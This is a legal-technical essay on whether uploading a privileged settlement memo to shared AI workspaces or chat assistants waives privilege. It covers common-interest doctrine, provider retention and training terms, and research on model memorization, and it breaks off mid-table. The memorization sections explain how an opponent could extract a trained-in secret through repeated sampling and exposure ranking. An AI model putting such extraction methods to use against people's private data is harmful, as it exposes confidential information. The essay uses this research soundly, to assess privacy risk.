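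The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012) requires the parties to communicate in pursuit of a joint strategy and under some form of agreement, which may be unwritten. Wanting the same outcome is not enough. Relying on an unwritten agreement is risky. FindLaw's *Statements before Joint Defense Agreement Reached Not Privileged* describes a former chief financial officer of Empire Blue Cross/Blue Shield who spoke at a meeting attended by his own lawyer and the company's, the day before the two sides reached a joint defense agreement. His statements were not privileged, and an appeals court upheld his conviction for perjury and obstruction of justice.

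Protection can also depend on who shares the material and who receives it. *Teleglobe* says that the material must go to the other ally's lawyer, and that giving it directly to the other client may destroy the privilege. This requirement is meant to ensure that the lawyers coordinating strategy decide what to share. Delaware's evidence rule contains it, but the Restatement does not emphasize it. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Krug* (2017), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, allowed a defendant turned government witness to testify about conversations among co-defendants. No lawyer had been present, and the defendants had not been seeking legal advice, passing it on or trying to communicate with a lawyer.

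A workspace makes that mistake easy. Two executives who discuss the weak points of their defense in a comment thread are in much the same position as the defendants in *Krug*, because no lawyer is taking part and the assistant does not count as one.

### Whether the allies must expect a lawsuit

In New York's state courts, the common-interest rule also requires that the shared communications relate to litigation that is pending or that the parties reasonably anticipate. The New York Court of Appeals held this in *Ambac Assurance Corp. v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), with two judges dissenting. An insurer wanted communications that Bank of America and the mortgage lender Countrywide had shared while their merger was pending. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the court reasoned that parties facing a lawsuit might stop coordinating if they feared having to disclose what they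 shared, but it did not think the same was true of parties to a business deal.

Attorney-client privilege has no such condition, and many courts do not add one to the common-interest rule. Section 76 of the Restatement covers "a litigated or nonlitigated matter." Minkoff, Hyland and Gong's *N.Y. Court of Appeals Narrowly Interprets Common Interest Exception to Attorney-Client Privilege* notes that *Ambac* put New York at odds with many federal courts, including the Second Circuit. In 2015 that court protected legal opinions that a businessman had shared with a group of banks to obtain favorable tax treatment. Katten's *Second Circuit Reaffirms That Attorney Client Privilege Is Not Waived By Sharing* explains that the banks' interest counted as a legal one even though they also had a large financial stake.

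A company cannot avoid *Ambac* simply by being in federal court. Federal courts generally apply state privilege law to state-law claims, which is why the Third Circuit looked to Delaware's rules in *Teleglobe*.

The settlement memo satisfies New York's condition because the lawsuit has already begun. The two companies would have been less safe a year earlier if they had used a workspace to exchange legal advice about a joint product when nobody expected a suit.

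### Why the provider is not an ally

The company that runs the workspace can also read what the allies upload, at least while processing it. It shares no legal interest with them, since it is not a defendant, has no lawyer working on their strategy, and charges the same whoever wins. In *Pacific Pictures*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a crime victim's claim that he and the prosecutors had a common interest, because he had no more in common with them than anyone who wanted the law upheld. A provider has even less in common with two defendants. The common-interest rule may protect the exchange between the allies, but they need another argument for why the provider's access does not waive the privilege.

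The provider might be the lawyers' agent, as Glickman was. The comparison is strongest if one of the lawyers opens the account for the joint defense, the contract binds the provider to confidentiality, and both clients understand the arrangement. An assistant that reconciles the two companies' sales records also does work like Glickman's. But Glickman was a professional whom the lawyers had chosen and could instruct, and the court in *Heppner* did not decide whether an assistant can fill that role.

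The workspace may instead be a tool, like the cloud storage lawyers already use. Quinn Emanuel argues that *Heppner*, *Warner* and *Morgan* all support this view, with protection depending on the person who directs the tool. That overstates how much the rulings agree, because Rakoff's footnote treated Anthropic as an outsider. Still, the tool argument suits a workspace that mostly stores and searches files, while the agency argument suits one that analyzes them. A careful group would write its contract so that it could make both arguments.

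### Who can waive, and to whom

Each ally can waive the privilege only for its own communications. *Teleglobe* traces this to the original joint-defense privilege, under which a defendant needed the consent of all the others to waive protection for shared information. Without such a rule, lawyers would be unwise to share anything, since any ally could disclose the whole group's secrets in exchange for a better deal.

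An ally that does waive privilege usually cannot limit the waiver to chosen recipients. Selective waiver is the theory that a client can disclose privileged material to one outsider, usually the government, and still withhold it from everyone else. The theory is appealing because it would let companies cooperate with investigators without handing their files to people suing them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) reports that ten federal appeals courts had rejected the theory by then and one, the Eighth Circuit, had adopted it.

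The tenth court was the Ninth Circuit, in a dispute over Superman. Marc Toberoff was in a joint venture with the heirs of the character's creators. A lawyer who had worked for one of Toberoff's companies left with copies of confidential documents, and D.C. Comics based a lawsuit on them. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the lawyer. The prosecutors sent Toberoff a grand jury subpoena for the documents, with a letter promising not to give them to private parties except as the law or a court required. Toberoff handed them over, and D.C. Comics then demanded them too.

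The Ninth Circuit ruled for D.C. Comics. It considered Toberoff's disclosure voluntary because he had asked for the subpoena and had not asserted privilege, although the subpoena allowed him to redact privileged material. The letter did not preserve the privilege either. According to Justia's summary, *Pacific Pictures Corp., et al. v. USDC-CALA* (2012), the court reasoned that privilege exists to encourage frank conversation when a client seeks advice, and a promise of secrecy made afterwards cannot have encouraged that conversation.

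An opponent could cite *Pacific Pictures* to argue that an AI provider's promise of confidentiality to a business customer protects privilege no better than the prosecutors' letter did. That is a fair objection to relying on the contract alone. But the prosecutors wanted the documents for their own investigation, while a provider that is barred from training on the files handles them only for the customer. The contract helps show that the provider is the customer's agent or tool. If the court decides that the provider is an ordinary outsider, *Pacific Pictures* suggests that a promise of secrecy will not preserve the privilege.

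### The memo in a shared workspace

Suppose the client's lawyer puts the settlement memo into a workspace that both defendants' lawyers use under a written agreement. The provider is not allowed to train on the files or disclose them voluntarily. This meets most of the requirements, but the defendants' interests may conflict over settlement. Although both want the plaintiff to recover as little as possible, each dollar one pays may reduce what the other has to pay. A co-defendant that knows the client would pay up to $4 million has a reason to offer less itself.

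The plaintiff could therefore argue that the defendants were opponents on this subject and that sharing the ceiling served no common interest. The client has a good answer if the two defendants were preparing a joint offer and needed to know how much each could contribute. If they were only sharing research on liability, the client's answer is weak, and the upload may have waived the privilege. Because a co-defendant is not the adversary in the lawsuit, work product protection would probably survive unless the co-defendant was already likely to pass the memo to the plaintiff.

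A manager at the co-defendant might copy the properly shared memo into a personal consumer account to ask how much more the client could afford. The client's privilege in the memo should survive even in a court that follows *Heppner*, because the co-defendant has no power to waive it. The plaintiff's best reply would be that the client was careless. That would be harder for the client to rebut if it had let anyone in either company download the memo than if it had restricted access to named lawyers. Either way, the memo should keep its work product protection.

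The co-defendant loses more, because its manager's questions and the assistant's replies are probably not privileged. If the manager also pasted in advice from the co-defendant's own lawyer, the plaintiff could cite Rakoff's footnote to argue that the co-defendant waived the privilege in that advice. The client could ask the court to black out its ceiling before the plaintiff sees the conversation, but the figure would still be in the log of a company with which the client has no contract.

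If the client's own chief executive does the copying instead, and has authority to waive, the client may lose the privilege in the memo. It cannot argue that it disclosed the figure only to a provider and not to the plaintiff, because that would be selective waiver. Work product protection would be its main defense. The co-defendant's documents in the workspace would stay privileged, as would any passage in the memo that repeats advice from the co-defendant's lawyer.

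### When the allies fall out

The co-defendant might later sue the client over how to divide the cost of a judgment, and ask for everything the client put in the workspace. *Teleglobe* explains that the common-interest rule protects shared material from outsiders but not in a lawsuit between the former allies. The memo could therefore be evidence in their dispute even though the plaintiff still has no right to see it.

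An advance agreement might let allies withhold privileged material from each other in a later lawsuit, but there is little precedent. The Restatement says clients who share one lawyer may make such an agreement, but concedes that its drafters found no direct authority. The Third Circuit found one case about such an agreement, and the court there refused to enforce it. Joint clients are expected to be open with each other partly because their shared lawyer owes candor to both, so allies with separate lawyers have a somewhat better argument for enforcement.

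The exception should reach only what the allies shared, which may be hard to determine in a workspace. Suppose the client kept the memo in a folder it thought was private, but the assistant could search that folder when answering the co-defendant's questions. The co-defendant would argue that the client had shared the memo, and the Kansas ruling on Codex and folder access would support that argument. The client would reply that it never meant to give the co-defendant access, and the workspace's permission settings would be important evidence.

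A former ally may also settle with the plaintiff and agree to testify. The client can object if the witness starts to repeat advice from the client's lawyer, but the remedy can come late. In *Schwimmer*, the Second Circuit ordered a hearing only after the defendant had been tried, convicted and sentenced to ten years. The judge then had to determine what the prosecutors would have known without the accountant's worksheets.

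### Access rules for the group

The cases suggest that allies' lawyers should sign an agreement before anyone uploads a document to a shared workspace, since the rule does not protect what the parties said before they agreed. They also suggest that the agreement should state its purpose narrowly enough to check each upload against it. For example, "defending the lawsuit" would cover research on liability. A client should not upload the most it would pay to settle unless the purpose includes a joint offer, and even then it could share its proposed contribution without revealing its maximum.

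Only named people should have access. It is safest to include only each ally's lawyers and the staff who work under them, because some courts protect shared material only when it goes to the receiving ally's lawyer. Executives can get what they need from their own lawyers. Each ally should also have a separate area that the shared assistant cannot search on behalf of anyone else.

Members should promise not to pass material on, and the promise should expressly cover other AI products, since a manager may not think of entering a memo into a chatbot as sharing it with an outsider. The group could adapt wording from the protective order in *Morgan*, which, according to Quinn Emanuel, bars the parties from putting confidential information into any AI platform unless a contract forbids the provider to train on it or disclose it to third parties. The group's agreement should apply the same condition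 to its own workspace and say that only the ally who supplied a document can waive its privilege.

A member should lose access as soon as it settles, changes sides or threatens to sue another member. No member should be able to block its removal by controlling the account, so the agreement needs to specify who can remove members and export files. The departing member should return or delete its copies unless it has a duty to keep them. The others should keep the workspace intact after cutting off its access, because companies that expect to sue each other generally have to preserve the evidence.

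## Finding out what the provider stores, trains on and must hand over

Allies who agree not to put documents into AI products that may train on them still need someone to check what each provider may do. The terms are usually spread over several documents and depend on the type of account. A provider that promises not to train on a memo in a business account may train on the same memo in a personal one.

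### Tracing a prompt through the documents

A lawyer who wants to know what will happen to the settlement memo can look in four places. The terms of service are the contract for using the product, including any rights the provider takes in what users type. The privacy policy describes what the provider collects, uses and discloses. A data-processing agreement is a contract governing how the provider may handle personal data for a business customer. The account settings record choices left to the user, such as whether to allow training. In each, the lawyer needs to find out what material the provider stores, how long it keeps that material, who may read it, whether the provider trains models on it, and what overrides a deletion.

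A lawyer can easily read the wrong document. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) excludes content that the company processes for business customers, whose contracts govern it. A data-processing agreement may also be the wrong one, because it normally covers only personal data, and a settlement ceiling may not count as personal data. The lawyer should therefore look in the main contract for a confidentiality clause that covers everything the customer submits.

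In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) collected the privacy documents of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened accounts to find the documents shown to users when they sign up or change settings. They found 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. Nearly every company described some of its practices only in documents other than its main privacy policy.

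The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chat window. For Google, the paper's text reports no clear way to opt out of training, but its summary table lists one. Since even researchers comparing these documents side by side described one company's opt-out inconsistently, a lawyer should not rely on a quick look. The study also covers only what the companies wrote, and outsiders can rarely check what they do.

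Microsoft said it did not train on the contents of uploaded files, so attaching the memo was safer in that respect than pasting it. Google kept chats with its Gemini assistant for 18 months by default, or for three years, disconnected from the user's account, if human reviewers had seen them. It told users not to enter confidential information. These were the terms in May 2025, and a lawyer should check the current ones.

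### Consumer accounts

OpenAI may train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out. It keeps a saved conversation until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal, security and safety reasons. If the user has allowed training, deletion also does not remove a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, and that copy may still name the client.

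ChatGPT also offers temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if the user had opted in. On August 28, 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that existing users had until October 8 to decide whether to allow training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic also extended its retention period from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. The changes applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business accounts.

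Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's is more useful to a lawyer because the new policy permits training unless the user turns it off. The new terms also cover old conversations that a user resumes, so a lawyer who reopened a conversation from early 2025 to ask one more question about the memo would make that conversation subject to the new terms.

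Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the five-year copy is de-identified. Turning training off later, or deleting the conversation, keeps that conversation out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove it from training runs already in progress or from finished models. Whether a model trained on the conversation could reveal the memo depends on memorization.

Even if a user opts out of training, Anthropic may still use conversations that the user sends as feedback. It may also use conversations that its safety systems flag, including to train models for its own safety team. It keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its automated systems gave them for up to seven. The safety systems are unlikely to flag a memo about settling a lawsuit, but they might flag a criminal defense lawyer's summary of an assault.

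### Business accounts and programming interfaces

Business customers can use an assistant through a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a firm's own software send text to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business data from either unless the customer agrees. The table shows their standard terms, without the exceptions for safety, legal duties and feedback. The retention terms for ChatGPT Enterprise come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and the other retention terms come from the companies' 2026 pages.

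| Account | Does the provider train on conversations? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No, unless the customer opts in | For a period the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Usually up to 30 days, but some features store data until the customer deletes it |
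| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years for training copies |
| Claude for Work and Claude Enterprise | No, unless the customer agrees | Until the user deletes them or the customer's chosen period ends, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API | No, unless the customer agrees | Up to 30 days, but some features store data for longer |

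The last row does not show that two of Anthropic's pages conflict. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. In *API and data retention*, a newer page for developers, it says it does not retain conversations by default, except with its newest models. A lawyer should assume 30 days unless the contract sets a shorter period.

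OpenAI also lets the administrators of a business account see users' content, and Enterprise customers can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days. The Daily Herald notes that Anthropic offers some administrators similar tools. If an organization uses Anthropic's compliance tools, Anthropic stores transcripts of the Cowork and Claude Code sessions that run on users' own machines. It keeps them for six years unless the organization has set its own limit. A law firm's administrators already owe its clients confidentiality, so their access matters less than the creation of another copy that an opponent could demand.

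### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is a provider's contractual promise not to store inputs and outputs after it returns the answer, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it mainly for their APIs, and customers need approval first. A firm's zero data retention agreement does not cover a memo that a lawyer types into the ordinary chat window of Claude Enterprise.

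Even within the API, the promise covers only some features. If the firm's software sends the memo's text in an ordinary request, neither company keeps the text. If the software first uploads the memo to the provider's file storage, the file stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the firm has set. Anthropic also keeps jobs submitted in batches for 29 days. Its API does not block features that fall outside the agreement, so a programmer can create a stored copy of the memo without seeing a warning. OpenAI cautions that some features may store data even when a customer has turned on zero data retention.

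Safety rules create further exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years despite the agreement. OpenAI keeps images for human review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can also end zero data retention for certain models by notifying the customer in writing, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then keep the content its filters flag and have people review it. With both providers, outside services that a firm connects to the model follow their own retention policies.

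Anthropic's newest models have stricter terms. *Covered Models* lists models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which the company requires at least 30 days' retention on every platform, including Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic says it needs this because some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that the company was backing away from the requirement after business customers objected. The headline overstates the change, since 30 days is still the default and the exemption available to eligible customers is temporary and covers only their own internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

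A firm with a zero-retention agreement can choose 30-day retention for one workspace to use these models there. Lawyers who use that workspace need to know this, because their requests no longer have the protection that the firm's other requests have. Even where zero data retention applies, how much it protects a memo depends on what happens while the provider processes the memo.

### Why a deleted conversation may survive

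Every deletion promise described here has an exception for legal duties. On May 13, 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which includes the *New York Times* suit, ordered OpenAI to preserve conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered businesses on ChatGPT's paid Team plan, as well as users of the Free, Plus and Pro versions and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect the Enterprise and university versions of ChatGPT, or API customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had not stored.

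Suppose the lawyer pasted the settlement memo into ChatGPT Plus in June 2025 and deleted the conversation that afternoon. OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of July. The order required the company to keep it, even though neither the lawyer nor the client was involved in the copyright dispute.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an update that October, the company wrote that it was still storing some user data from April to September because the *Times* continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could access the data, and OpenAI gave no date for deleting it. OpenAI was defending its own conduct in the dispute, but it had little reason to exaggerate how much deleted data it still held.

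The order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations was separate from the order to preserve logs. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the production order over OpenAI's objection that it invaded users' privacy. Stein reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls the government secretly records, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. His reasoning resembles Judge Rakoff's use of Anthropic's privacy policy in *Heppner*, although Stein was not deciding whether anything was privileged.

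OpenAI can therefore delete new conversations on its usual schedule, but a court could issue a similar order to any provider. The New York City Bar Association concludes from the 2025 order that many privilege disputes will be about the stored log, not the trained model. An order can preserve only what the provider still has, so a short retention period protects the memo better than a promise to resist demands for it.

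The lawyer may also have no right to delete the conversation, because the duty to preserve evidence can cover conversations with an assistant, even privileged ones. The lawyer therefore needs to choose a retention period before typing in the memo.

In a Michigan lawsuit, a tire company used a former salesman's ChatGPT history against him. The company had accused him of taking its customers to a rival. Waldvogel and De Vynck recount that he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. His lawyer later volunteered a search of his devices, and the company used the conversation to argue that he had tampered with evidence. The judge found compelling evidence that he had intentionally withheld information and ordered payment of some of the company's legal fees.

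That was one of the 12 cases the two reporters found for the *Washington Post*. They also cite OpenAI's figures on requests from governments and police, which led it to disclose data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025. This was over four times as many as a year earlier, but a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The low rate should not reassure the client much because, unlike most users, the client has an opponent who would benefit from finding this conversation.

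### Share links and feedback buttons

Users can also expose a conversation by clicking a share button, which creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. Search engines may list the page if the provider allows it, as happened with Grok. King and colleagues note that OpenAI let search engines index shared ChatGPT conversations until a public backlash led it to remove the feature. They found that Amazon also let search engines index conversations shared from its Nova assistant, after removing the user's name.

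A lawyer sending the client the shortened memo should copy it into the firm's usual secure system instead of sharing a link. A public page would also make waiver much easier to argue than in *Heppner*, where the user had at least kept his conversations out of public view.

Feedback buttons are a less conspicuous risk. Mireshghallah and Li point out that if a user rates one ChatGPT reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI's terms allow it to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Choosing the better of two replies can also send the conversation to the company. If the lawyer pastes in the memo and gives the summary a thumbs up, the terms would allow OpenAI to train on the memo too.

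Anthropic's terms are similar, and they apply to business accounts too. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user and the customer. The stored copy leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied their contents into the conversation. A firm that has negotiated a ban on training should therefore tell its staff not to rate replies.

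### The memo in two Claude accounts

The table below shows what happens to the memo when the lawyer pastes it as text into the chat window of two Anthropic accounts, a personal Claude Pro account with training left on and a Claude Enterprise account on standard terms. The Enterprise account keeps the memo out of routine training, but Anthropic still has a readable copy. If the lawyer uses Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic keeps the text for at least 30 days in either account, even if the lawyer deletes the conversation sooner.

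| Question | Claude Pro, training on | Claude Enterprise, standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic store? | The memo, the request and the reply | The memo, the request and the reply |
| How long does it keep the conversation? | Until the lawyer deletes it, then up to 30 days; a de-identified training copy for up to five years | Until the lawyer deletes it or the firm's chosen period ends, then up to 30 days |
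| Who may read it? | Anyone who can open the account, and Anthropic's reviewers in some cases | Anyone who can open the account, some of the firm's administrators, and Anthropic's reviewers in some cases |
| Does Anthropic train on it? | It may | No, unless the firm agrees or the lawyer rates a reply |
| What if a safety filter flags it? | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and use it to train safety models | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years |
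| What if the lawyer clicks thumbs up? | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years |
| What can deletion not undo? | Training that has already started or finished, and copies kept for safety, feedback or legal reasons | Copies kept for safety, feedback or legal reasons |
| What could a court order reach? | Whatever Anthropic or the lawyer still has, subject to any privilege or work product claim | Whatever Anthropic, the lawyer or the firm still has, subject to any privilege or work product claim |

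## Estimating whether a model will memorize a secret

If Anthropic trains a model on the memo from the lawyer's Claude Pro account, the opposing lawyer might be able to get the settlement figure out of that model. Researchers have planted invented secrets in training data and tried to recover them. Their results give a rough idea of when the risk is serious, though no experiment gives the probability for this memo and this model. The results depend on what counts as memorization, and Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out that the parties, courts and scholars in copyright disputes over AI do not agree on what the word means.

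### Four measures of memorization

The most common measure is discoverable extraction. A researcher gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The beginning and the continuation are often 50 tokens each. The researcher usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so the output is always the same and one attempt is enough.

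Assistants normally pick tokens with some randomness, though, and an opponent can ask the same question thousands of times. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore counted how many attempts someone would need to get the passage at least once with a chosen probability. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and the probability of at least one success is

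1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 90 percent after about 2,300.

In one of their examples, the model's most probable token matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding diverged from the original and never returned to it. With random sampling, the model reproduced the whole 50-token passage 16.2 percent of the time. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of openly published models, on 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron. The version with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3 percent of the passages under greedy decoding and 9.04 percent with enough random attempts.

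Repeated attempts help most when an attacker can check the answers, as a thief can with a credit card number. The opposing lawyer can't check a settlement ceiling. Suppose the model gives the true figure once in 1,000 answers and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining 9,999 figures. A thousand answers will probably include the true figure, but also about 950 different wrong ones, and the lawyer couldn't tell which was true. After 100,000 answers, the true figure will have appeared about 100 times and each of the others about 10 times, so the lawyer could identify it.

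Because people like round numbers, a model might also suggest $5,000,000 for any company facing a similar lawsuit. Counterfactual memorization allows for this by comparing a model that trained on a text with one that trained on everything except that text. If the two models suggest $5,000,000 equally often, the memo made no difference. This is the best definition for the lawyer's purposes, but an opponent can't train the second model. Researchers often avoid the problem by planting random secrets, which a model should produce more often than other random strings only if it trained on them.

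Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced exposure, a measure for secrets with a known format. The researcher ranks every possible secret by the probability the model gives it, with the most probable at rank 1, and calculates

exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the true secret).

The figure in the memo has 10,000 possible values. If the true value ranks first, its exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum. Exposure falls by one bit each time the rank doubles, so it is 6.6 bits at rank 100 and 1 bit at rank 5,000.

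If a model has learned nothing about the memo, it is equally likely to rank the true figure anywhere in the list. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives the expected exposure without memorization as about 1, which is the exposure at the middle of the list. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1.44, the average exposure over all ranks. A result between 1 and 1.5 is therefore no evidence of memorization.

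Exposure can reveal a leak too weak to show up in the model's answers. But high exposure does not guarantee that the model will state the secret, because even the top-ranked figure may have a low probability. Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and found that the model ranked it first, about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number. Several of the next most probable numbers differed from it by only one or two digits. Leaking a figure close to a settlement ceiling could be almost as damaging as leaking the exact one, so tests that count only exact matches may understate the harm.

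### The argument that a private prompt is too rare to memorize

Robert Mahari, a former associate director of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, argues in his 2026 article for CodeX, *Misunderstanding Memorization*, that the risk to a privileged prompt is negligible. The New York City Bar Association adopts his argument in a report, but Mahari was a member of both the group that wrote the report and the committee that reviewed it, so it is not independent support.

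Mahari assumes that one user's privileged information is unique and so appears at most once in any training dataset. A model is about 1,000 times more likely to reproduce a text that appears ten times in its training data than one that appears once. Studies of counterfactual memorization also find that rare texts have little effect. Mahari concludes that a model is very unlikely to memorize the prompt in a form that another user could retrieve.

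He also considers research showing that fine-tuning can increase memorization, but correctly notes that this doesn't affect a prompt the provider never selects for fine-tuning. His point doesn't help a lawyer whose prompt was selected.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, similarly argues that memorization is rare relative to the size of modern training data and concentrated in heavily duplicated text. Good evidence shows that repetition matters, but it is harder to conclude from this that the risk for the settlement memo is negligible.

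### Where the thousandfold ratio comes from

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, trained on web text, generate large amounts of text without a prompt. They looked for 100-character stretches that exactly matched the training data and counted how often each occurred there. Stretches that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often, on average, as those that occurred once.

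A ratio does not show how likely either event is. If a model reproduces a single-copy text once in a billion attempts and a ten-copy text once in a million, the lawyer can ignore both. With the same ratio, a single-copy rate of one in a million means a ten-copy rate of one in 1,000, and an opponent who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of seeing the ten-copy text. The ratio is therefore reassuring about a memo that appears once only if the single-copy rate is tiny, and it means that a memo that appears ten times is at much greater risk.

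Kandpal and colleagues found that their models very rarely reproduced text that appeared only once in the training data. But the models generated text without a prompt, whereas an opponent would ask about a particular client and lawsuit. The experiment also looked for exact matches of 100 characters, and a settlement figure has fewer than a dozen. The larger of two similarly trained models reproduced more training text at every level of repetition. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the rate of reproduction, even for text that appeared only once.

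Their results support Mahari more strongly on whether an outsider could recognize a leak. They tried three methods of telling copied text from text the model had made up, and all three did little better than chance overall on single-copy text. When they set the best method to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 made-up passages, it caught 10 percent of the single-copy passages and up to 60 percent of the most repeated ones.

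### Secrets planted during pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) report absolute results for a small number of copies. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English text. They inserted invented biographies, book passages and test questions into some of the training data, with 1 to 256 copies of each, and held back other texts for comparison.

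The first test measured whether someone could tell which biographies the 8-billion-weight model had trained on. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. For the model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best method scored 0.57 for biographies with one copy, 0.69 for four copies and 0.90 for sixteen, and made essentially no mistakes at 64.

They then tried to recover missing details, such as the university a person had attended. After 16 copies, the model trained on 100 billion tokens was nearly 100 percent accurate if the attacker already knew the rest of the biography, but much less accurate if the attacker knew only the name. The opposing lawyer is closer to the well-informed attacker, since both sides in a lawsuit know the parties, the injuries and the trial date.

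These results support Mahari's view of a single copy in pretraining, although one can have some effect. On three of the tests that Wei and colleagues inserted, one copy raised the model's accuracy on the questions it had seen. Sixteen copies made the biographies easy to recover, even though they were a tiny share of the billions of tokens in the training data.

Commercial models differ from these in ways that could either reduce or increase memorization. Models memorized less when the same texts were diluted in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion, and companies train on far more than 500 billion. But the 8-billion-weight model memorized more than the 1-billion-weight one. Hayes and colleagues also found more memorization in larger models, with greedy decoding recovering 0.76 percent of the Enron passages from a model with 1 billion weights and 3.07 percent from one with 12 billion. Memorization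 also depends on when the text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, memorization of it had faded by the end, whereas text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to recover than text spread throughout.

### How one memo becomes several copies

A private text can appear more than once in the training data, because a lawyer may paste several drafts of the same memo into different conversations. A single conversation can also repeat the memo, since the software normally includes earlier messages in the context for each new reply. If the provider turns each reply and the messages before it into a separate training example, a memo followed by ten replies appears in ten examples. Customers can't easily find out whether a provider does this.

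*Privacy Regularization* (2021) describes an experiment that added 14 invented secrets to each author's emails in a collection, repeated between 1 and 50 times, to imitate someone who mentions the same private fact in many messages.

Providers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on deduplicated text reproduced about 20 times less of its training data. But the filter removed only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, so it would miss a short sentence about the ceiling that the lawyer reworded in each draft.

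Rewording does not prevent memorization either. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies and could still recover personal details. With many repetitions, an attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies. Varied wording may teach a model the fact itself rather than one particular sentence.

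### Secrets planted during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, so each example has more influence on the model. In early experiments, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a tiny model of about 600,000 weights on it. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. This model was far simpler than an assistant, but the result shows that a model can memorize text that appears only once in its training data.

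In the experiment closest to the settlement memo, researchers at OpenAI planted random four-digit codes, which also have 10,000 possible values (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026, *Unmasking the Secret Code*). In one task, the model learned to rewrite rough emails as formal ones, some of which ended with a code. In another, it sorted bank customers' questions by topic and repeated a reference number. A third task used screenshots and longer codes, which the researchers ranked against 19,999 decoys.

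Each task trained the model to predict the assistant's reply from the user's message, but not to predict the message itself. In some runs the message contained the code, so the model could copy it into the reply. In others the researchers had blacked it out, so the model could produce the code only by associating it with the surrounding text. After training, they removed the code from the message and measured the code's exposure.

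The table shows median exposures and the rank each implies. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, and the other two are Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion.

| Model | Copies of each code | Code in the user's message? | Other planted codes | Exposure | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | No | Also 8 copies each | 4 | 625 of 10,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | No | Also 16 copies each | 13.3 | 1 of 10,000 |
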